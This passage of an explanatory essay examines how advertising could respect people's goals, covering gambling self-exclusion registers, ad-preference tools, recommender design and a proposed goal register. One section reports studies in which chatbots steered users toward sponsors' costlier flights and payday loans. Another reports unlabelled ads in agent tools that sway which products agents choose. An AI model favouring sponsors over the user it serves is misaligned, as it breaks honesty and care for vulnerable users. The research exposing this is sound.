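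The rule on deception is more useful when a company has made a promise. In 2024 the FTC accused Monument, an online service for people who want to stop drinking, of promising confidentiality and then passing its users' data to advertising companies, including Meta. Monument settled and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. Its users had declared a goal much like Ruth's, but the FTC was enforcing the company's promise to them. If a chatbot company publicly promised not to show people ads that conflicted with their goals, and then showed them anyway, the FTC could use the same argument. Companies' own ad rules can therefore have some legal force in the United States, as long as they are clear enough for others to tell when a company has broken them.

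Britain has a rule that could stop Ruth's ad without anyone needing to know about her diet. Since 5 January 2026, it has banned paid online ads for "less healthy" food and drink at all times, and television ads for them between 5.30 am and 9 pm. The ban covers products in listed categories, including croissants and similar pastries, that do badly on a nutritional score. An almond croissant almost certainly would do badly, so the ad would be illegal if a large bakery chain paid for it.

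However, businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, so a neighbourhood bakery can still advertise its croissants. A large chain can advertise its brand as long as the ad doesn't show an identifiable unhealthy product, and it can post pictures of pastry on its own Instagram account. The government introduced the limits mainly to reduce childhood obesity. They apply equally to Ruth and to her neighbour, who is happy to be a man who eats pastry at night, and they don't help someone who has given up drinking or betting.

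### Declarations that companies must obey

Ruth's right under the GDPR to object to direct marketing is the closest thing she has to an enforceable declaration. Once she objects, a company must stop using her data for it, including for related profiling, whatever its commercial reasons. Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, relied on this right in a case against Meta, which settled in March 2025 by agreeing to stop using her data to target ads at her. Warby's objective test doesn't weaken this right and may even help people who use it, because a court that takes a ticked box at face value should treat a clear refusal the same way.

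But Ruth wants to avoid pastry, and the right only lets her refuse a use of her data. If she objects, the system can no longer use her Thursday orders, but she may still see a croissant ad shown to everyone in the area. She would also lose personalised ads she might like, such as the one for the cookery class. She can't use the right to object only to a company using her data to tempt her to eat sugar.

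Gamblers can make that kind of declaration. Anyone who registers with GAMSTOP, Great Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, chooses a period of six months, one year or five years and can't cancel it early. Every online gambling company with a British licence must take the person off its marketing lists and refuse their bets. Australia has a similar national register, BetStop, which people can join for three months to life. Licensed companies there may not send them marketing and must close their betting accounts.

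Under these registers, a person's earlier decision overrides what they want later. If a man registers in January and is desperate to bet on a match in March, the company must refuse him, even if he insists he has changed his mind. Sugden's objection to steering people has little force here, because the man asked for the restriction himself. The fixed period also reduces the worry about outdated goals, since he can decide again when it ends.

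Registers protect only people who sign up, and those people may not be the ones who most need protection. In Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger's grocery experiments, the customers whose choices shifted most were less likely to accept a commitment. Registered gamblers can still find unlicensed websites. They may also see betting ads on television or in their social media feeds, because the registers mainly stop companies from contacting them directly.

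No country has a similar register for sugar, and the system would be hard to copy. A betting company has to check who its customers are and can lose its licence if it takes bets from someone on the list. A bakery needs no such licence, usually doesn't know its customers' names, and would have no way of recognising Ruth.

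## Which designs could make advertising respect a person's goals?

Someone who has given up gambling can already ask Google and Meta for fewer gambling ads. Ruth has fewer options, because these settings mostly cover a short list of sensitive topics that doesn't include food.

Google lets signed-in users limit ads about alcohol, dating, gambling, pregnancy and parenting, and weight loss, but it allows all five by default. YouTube offered the alcohol and gambling limits from December 2020, and Google announced the other three in April 2022, according to 9to5Google's *Google now lets you limit gambling, dating, pregnancy, and other sensitive ads* (2022). Popular Science's *Facebook is making a big change in how it serves ads* reports that Facebook's limits started with alcohol, parenting, pets and politics, and that it planned to add gambling and weight loss the following year. Snapchat has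 no setting for gambling ads, but Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube do, and Gamban's *How To Limit Gambling Ads On Social Media 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that makes gambling-blocking software, explains where to find it.

Google's ad limits apply only on Search, YouTube and Discover. An airline ad can still show champagne to someone who has limited alcohol ads. Someone who has limited dating ads may still see them after searching for dating apps. Similarly, a man who has limited gambling ads could presumably see them if he searched for a betting site in a weak moment.

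The weight-loss limit would suit Maya, because Google defines the category as dieting and related products, but it wouldn't hide ads for croissants. Google's *Customise your ads experience* describes a broader option that lets people ask for fewer ads about ordinary topics or brands. Ruth could use it to see fewer ads from one bakery, but she might still see ads from others.

Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, refers readers to Facebook's own tools in *Controlling gambling related content you see on Facebook*, so it matters whether those tools work.

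### Choosing "See less" on Facebook

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested Meta's "See less" setting on 201 Facebook users. Some had young children, and the others had dieted. The researchers asked a random half of each group to choose "See less" for parenting or for body weight control. Everyone submitted ads from their feeds in three rounds, about a week apart. The table compares the first round, before anyone changed the setting, with the last. An ad only somewhat related to the topic counts as half an ad.

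| Topic | Group | Related ads, first round | Related ads, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Left the setting alone | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control | Chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control | Left the setting alone | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Most of the increases probably occurred because Castleman and Korolova had asked people who saw no related ads to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers. People who chose "See less" did better than the others on both topics, but the differences could be due to chance. Each person supplied at most 22 ads, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the setting came nowhere near removing the ads, since the share of weight-control ads tripled among people who had asked for fewer of them.

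Facebook had promised that people who chose "See less" would get fewer ads on the topic, and that advertisers couldn't target them by their interest in it. The second promise makes sense when advertisers pick interests from a list. But a diet company that lets Meta's software choose its audience hasn't picked any interest for the setting to block. Castleman and Korolova suspect this is why the setting did so little, though they couldn't see which advertisers used the software. Some of the problematic ads that Ali and colleagues collected had no specific targeting to block either. To work reliably, "See less" would have to change how Meta ranks ads as well as what advertisers can select.

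### Telling TikTok "Not Interested"

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that a clear refusal on TikTok can work quickly but not last. Each of their automated accounts watched every video it was offered on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting). Within 200 videos, that topic made up between 38% and 45% of the feed. The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could treat identical accounts differently and compare the results.

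In a test on TikTok, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was about as low as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The "Not Interested" button is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press on the video, so many people may never find it.

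Some accounts then went back to watching the topic they had been refusing. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if such an account received significantly more of those videos than a copy that kept refusing them. Accounts that had only skipped videos relapsed in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Accounts that had used "Not Interested" relapsed in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run.

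TikTok seems to treat "Not Interested" as strong evidence of a person's taste, but lets later viewing outweigh it. That is reasonable for someone who is bored with cooking. Someone trying to stop betting needs an instruction that stays in force until they withdraw it, because otherwise a single lapse can bring the betting videos back. The study covered TikTok's video feed, not its ad system, and the accounts it used rejected a topic more persistently than most people would.

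### Showing Ruth the fruit dessert

Anwar and colleagues propose changing a recommendation system's objective to maximise the enrichment of what a person ends up consuming, which may not be what the system showed her.

Suppose Ruth gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation a weight of 0.7 when she chooses, and the crisps she has at home score 2 for enrichment and 7 for temptation. Their total score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.5, so she will eat them unless the system shows her something that scores higher.

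| What the system shows | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | What Ruth eats | Enrichment she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | Crisps | 2 |
| Pastry | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | Pastry | 1 |
| Fruit dessert | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | Fruit dessert | 5 |

A system that always showed the most enriching food would show Ruth the salad, but she would eat crisps instead. A system trained on her clicks would show the pastry. The best choice is the fruit dessert, because it is tempting enough for her to choose it over the crisps and does her more good.

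Usually the system won't know what she has at home, so it has to work with averages:

expected enrichment = chance she takes the item × its enrichment + chance she doesn't × enrichment of what she has instead

Suppose that on half of all nights Ruth has only apples at home, with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 2. The apples score 3.2, so on those nights she chooses the salad and gets 9. Showing the salad every night gives her an average of (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5, compared with 5 for the dessert. If she has crisps on more than four nights in seven, the dessert is better again. The better ad therefore depends on what she has at home. Anwar and colleagues suggest estimating from people's choices how strongly such alternatives attract them, and asking about the alternatives' value in short surveys.

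Sometimes it is best to recommend nothing. If a student would otherwise be revising for an exam, even a fairly good video may leave her worse off, so the rule favours showing her something dull enough to send her back to work. Anwar and colleagues prove that a system which picks the best item for each occasion also gets the highest total over time, provided it knows everything except which alternative the person will have each time.

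In a simulation of 1,000 users choosing among 250 items, the rule beat systems that ranked items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks, even when it had to estimate users' tastes from their past behaviour. When the alternatives off the platform were worse for users but more tempting, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment, because a cat video might keep someone away from an online casino when a lecture won't.

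A second test used 32 million real film ratings. The data didn't record which films people had been choosing between, so the team reconstructed those options from the dates of the ratings. The rule again beat recommendations based on ratings or clicks. But in both tests the users chose exactly as the model assumes. The results therefore show that the rule works if the model is right, but nobody has yet shown that it would make real people better off.

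The research also concerned content rather than ads. A video service can recommend any video it holds, but an ad system can show an ad for a fruit dessert only if somebody pays for it. The salad seller may bid very little. A system learns how tempting something is partly by showing it to people, which can do harm.

Some of the technology for adjusting ads to each person already exists. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, withholds certain types of ad from some users and measures how their use of the app changes. Snap then uses models to predict how much each type of ad would reduce a particular person's use. It runs 18 of these models every week on hundreds of millions of users, and the paper suggests using their predictions to adjust the value of each candidate ad. But Ruth may use Instagram just as much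 after ordering croissants at night. To protect her goal, a platform would have to predict whether she would regret the order, which would require asking some people whether they regretted theirs.

### Blocked hours and ads with no memory

A platform could let Ruth block food ads between nine at night and seven in the morning without learning why she wanted to. If her problem is present bias, this would remove the ads when twenty-minute delivery is most likely to defeat her plan. The evidence is indirect, since people chose somewhat lighter lunches when they ordered in advance, but those experiments changed when people ordered, not when they saw ads. The system might also start showing her the ads just before nine, when she may be nearly as easy to tempt.

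A cooling-off period after the purchase would come too late to help Ruth. EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases, but it exempts food that spoils quickly, and she has usually eaten the croissants by half past ten. An app that let her require an hour's wait between ordering and dispatch might work better. A delay can also protect the limits people set for themselves. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, changes to people's phone limits took effect only the next day, so they couldn't lift a limit as soon as they wanted to scroll.

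Another option is to match ads only to the page on the screen. An ad system that kept no record of Ruth's orders couldn't learn that she gives in at ten. But the page itself can also reveal a weakness. An article on giving up sugar might carry ads for chocolate. Google also warns that a search can still bring up ads on a topic the person has limited.

Google's Topics system, which the company has since decided to retire, was a compromise between the two. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) describes how the Chrome browser sorted the websites a person visited into 469 topics and kept five for each week. An advertiser's software could request at most three, one from each of the past three weeks, and 5% of the time the browser gave it a random topic instead. The full browsing history stayed on the person's device. Topics was designed to help advertisers find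 interested people, but the same system could store a list of things a person wants to avoid.

Rules about data are also hard to check. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how auditors tested whether platforms obey the EU's ban on profiling people by health and other sensitive data. YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers being unable to select such data when choosing an audience. Meta's auditors relied partly on contracts that made advertisers responsible for the data they used. Neither check would detect a system that inferred who was ill from what people watched and bought.

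### What a label can and can't do

Labels made little difference when a chatbot was persuading people to choose sponsored books, and Ruth already knows that the croissant ad is an ad. A label that explained why she was seeing it might help more if it told her which setting to change. Facebook's explanations often didn't do this. Castleman and Korolova found that, for ads for local services and events, 67% of the explanations gave only general details such as age, language and country, and a user can't act on being told that an advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States.

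Labels may be more useful to software than to readers, because a filter can hide every post labelled as a pastry ad, so Ruth doesn't have to notice the label or resist the picture. The filter depends on advertisers using the labels, and in Solarova and colleagues' audit, most of the promotional posts that TikTok showed to minors had none.

### Blockers and better questions

An ad blocker stops a web page from loading anything from a list of known advertising addresses. It works well in a browser but poorly inside the Instagram app, which delivers ads and friends' posts together. It also blocks ads a person might welcome, such as one for a cookery class, along with ads for croissants. Gamban suggests muting words such as "odds" and "slots" on social media, which is more selective but will hide some posts that aren't about gambling.

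With a chatbot, a user can try asking a better question. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test in which a flight-booking assistant could recommend a sponsor's expensive flight or a cheaper one. This time, the researchers added a short instruction to the customer's message and ran each version 100 times on each of twelve models. These are the shares of replies that recommended the sponsored flight:

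| Instruction from the customer, paraphrased | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

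Asking for a table worked better than changing the company's instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsor 26% of the time, down from 45%.

The two most explicit instructions also told the model to choose the cheapest flight, which the customer in the original test had never asked for. So part of the improvement comes from the customer saying what she wants. That is encouraging for Ruth, who could ask the chatbot for a table of breakfasts with the sugar content of each, leaving out anything above 5 grams. But she would have to suspect a problem before she thought to ask, and such instructions can't remove an ad that the company places beside the answer.

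These instructions may not help the people in most danger, either. The researchers didn't try them in the payday loan test, where the open models promoted the loans in 958 of 1,000 replies and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. They argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare options, and that only safety training by the model's developer can stop models from promoting such loans. Both OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were old, so newer models may behave better.

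### Sending an agent to the shop

Ruth could avoid the pictures altogether by telling an AI agent to do her weekly shopping without buying anything sweet. The agent wouldn't get hungry at ten o'clock, but the way products are presented can still influence it. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording changed which products agents chose.

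Pouryousef and colleagues looked for ads in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools such as a shop's search function. In November 2026 they examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP services and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). The true number is probably higher, because many services require a login and the team tried only a limited set of queries. They also found 173 advertising networks that target agents, so companies expect the market to grow.

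The ads the researchers collected would be hard for an agent to recognise. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit label, and nearly two thirds of the links hid where they led. EasyList, a standard list used by ad blockers, matched only 4.5% of the links. Many of the ads also depended on the apparent purpose of the agent's query. When the researchers kept a query's subject but changed its purpose, for example by asking to buy something online, the tools often returned quite different ads.

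Even when a tool labels an ad, the label reaches only the agent, which may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard note to each paid item, with the advertiser's name, the reason the item was selected and where its link leads. The user's software could then display the note even if the agent left it out. Ruth's software could also discard paid items before the agent read them. This works only if the company running the tool is honest about which items are paid.

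### Paying for a service without ads

If Ruth pays for a version of Instagram without ads, the platform no longer earns anything by showing her the croissant ad, but she may still see pastries in posts from bakeries and influencers.

Paying also doesn't remove all the data a platform already holds about a person. For *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) subscribed to ad-free versions of Instagram, Facebook and X, and requested their account data before, during and after the subscriptions. Instagram removed four of the seven files it used only for advertising, Facebook removed five of twelve, and X removed none of its six. Instagram and Facebook kept a list of categories that advertisers had used to reach the accounts, but added nothing new to it. X kept recording when the researchers installed or logged in to certain other apps, so that it could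 later connect these events with ads.

This matters most to someone who stops paying. For example, a man who subscribes while giving up gambling and later cancels to save money could return to a system that still has old information about what tempts him. The researchers tested only two accounts, both their own, and they couldn't check whether the companies had handed over everything.

They also surveyed 255 people in the EU, many of them lawyers or technology workers. About 69% thought platforms should collect less data from paying subscribers, but only 17% expected platforms to do so. A third said that if platforms kept collecting as much data, it would affect their decision to subscribe.

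### Secret goals, lost revenue and paternalism

Any system that acts on a goal has to store it, and a goal often reveals a weakness. A list of people trying to stop gambling would be very valuable to an unscrupulous casino. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) reports that users, advertising companies and regulators agree that some information is too sensitive for advertising. Advertising companies already forbid targeting people by "personal hardship", such as a divorce. A failed attempt to stop drinking surely belongs in the same category, but a platform can't hide beer ads from someone without some sign that he wants them hidden.

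The platform also loses money whenever a person's goal removes the most valuable ad, though another ad takes its place and offsets part of the loss. Spotify's *Managing your ad preferences* tells listeners that limiting a topic won't change how many ads they hear. In the earlier auction example, replacing the croissants with the cookery class cost the platform 2 cents a showing, or $7.30 a year if Ruth would have seen the ad every night. A betting firm might pay far more to reach a heavy gambler, so platforms have the least financial incentive to protect the people at risk of the largest losses.

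The remaining worry is paternalism. Anwar and colleagues reply that their rule doesn't impose values on users, because it serves what users want to optimise. They think a platform has to choose between a person's impulses and her considered aims in any case, and suggest letting users decide at the start which kind of recommendations they want. That is a good answer if Ruth has made the choice herself and can change it, but it is less convincing if the system guesses. If a platform inferred from her sugar-free recipes that she was on a diet and hid every dessert without telling her, it would be treating a guess as her decision, and it might keep doing so long after she had dropped the diet.

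### A proposal for a goal register

A goal register could deal with much of this, though nobody has tested the idea. It borrows from gambling self-exclusion, but it would hide ads without stopping anyone from buying.

Ruth would open a setting on her phone and enter "pastries and sweets, six months". She wouldn't have to give a reason, and the entry would stay on the phone. When Instagram had space for an ad, it would send the phone its five highest-ranked ads, each with a standard product category. The phone would show the first one whose category wasn't on her list, which on Thursday at ten would be the cookery class.

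The platform might still work out what was on her list from the ads her phone skipped. The phone could hide this by occasionally skipping ads at random, much as Topics sometimes returned a random topic, but random skips wouldn't protect her for long. Suppose one person in 100 lists pastries, and every phone also skips one ad in 20 at random. After a single skipped pastry ad, the chance that Ruth has listed pastries is only

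0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

After three skipped pastry ads in a row, it is about 99%. The phone should therefore report the ads it showed only in totals across many people, which are enough to bill the bakery. The law should also ban companies from using skipped ads to build a profile.

The same rules would have to apply to every large platform, because otherwise a company that honoured the register would lose the most lucrative ads to rivals that didn't. Small bakeries would only have to choose the right category for their ads.

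To keep the register from becoming paternalistic, only Ruth could add an entry, and she could still search for croissants and order them. New entries would take effect at once, and removals the next day. Each entry would expire unless she renewed it, so a January resolution wouldn't affect her ads for years. Companies could use the register only to remove ads, never to choose them, so if Maya entered a wish to lose weight, they couldn't use it to show her an ad for a diet plan. She could still use the register to hide food ads, but that would probably do her little harm.

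The register wouldn't cover an influencer's post about free croissants, and an advertiser could try to get around it by labelling a pastry a breakfast food. As with the gambling registers, the people who most need it might not sign up. A trial could measure how much it helps those who do. Entries would take effect immediately for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and after three months for the other half. Researchers would compare what the two groups bought during those three months and ask all the volunteers each week which purchases they regretted.
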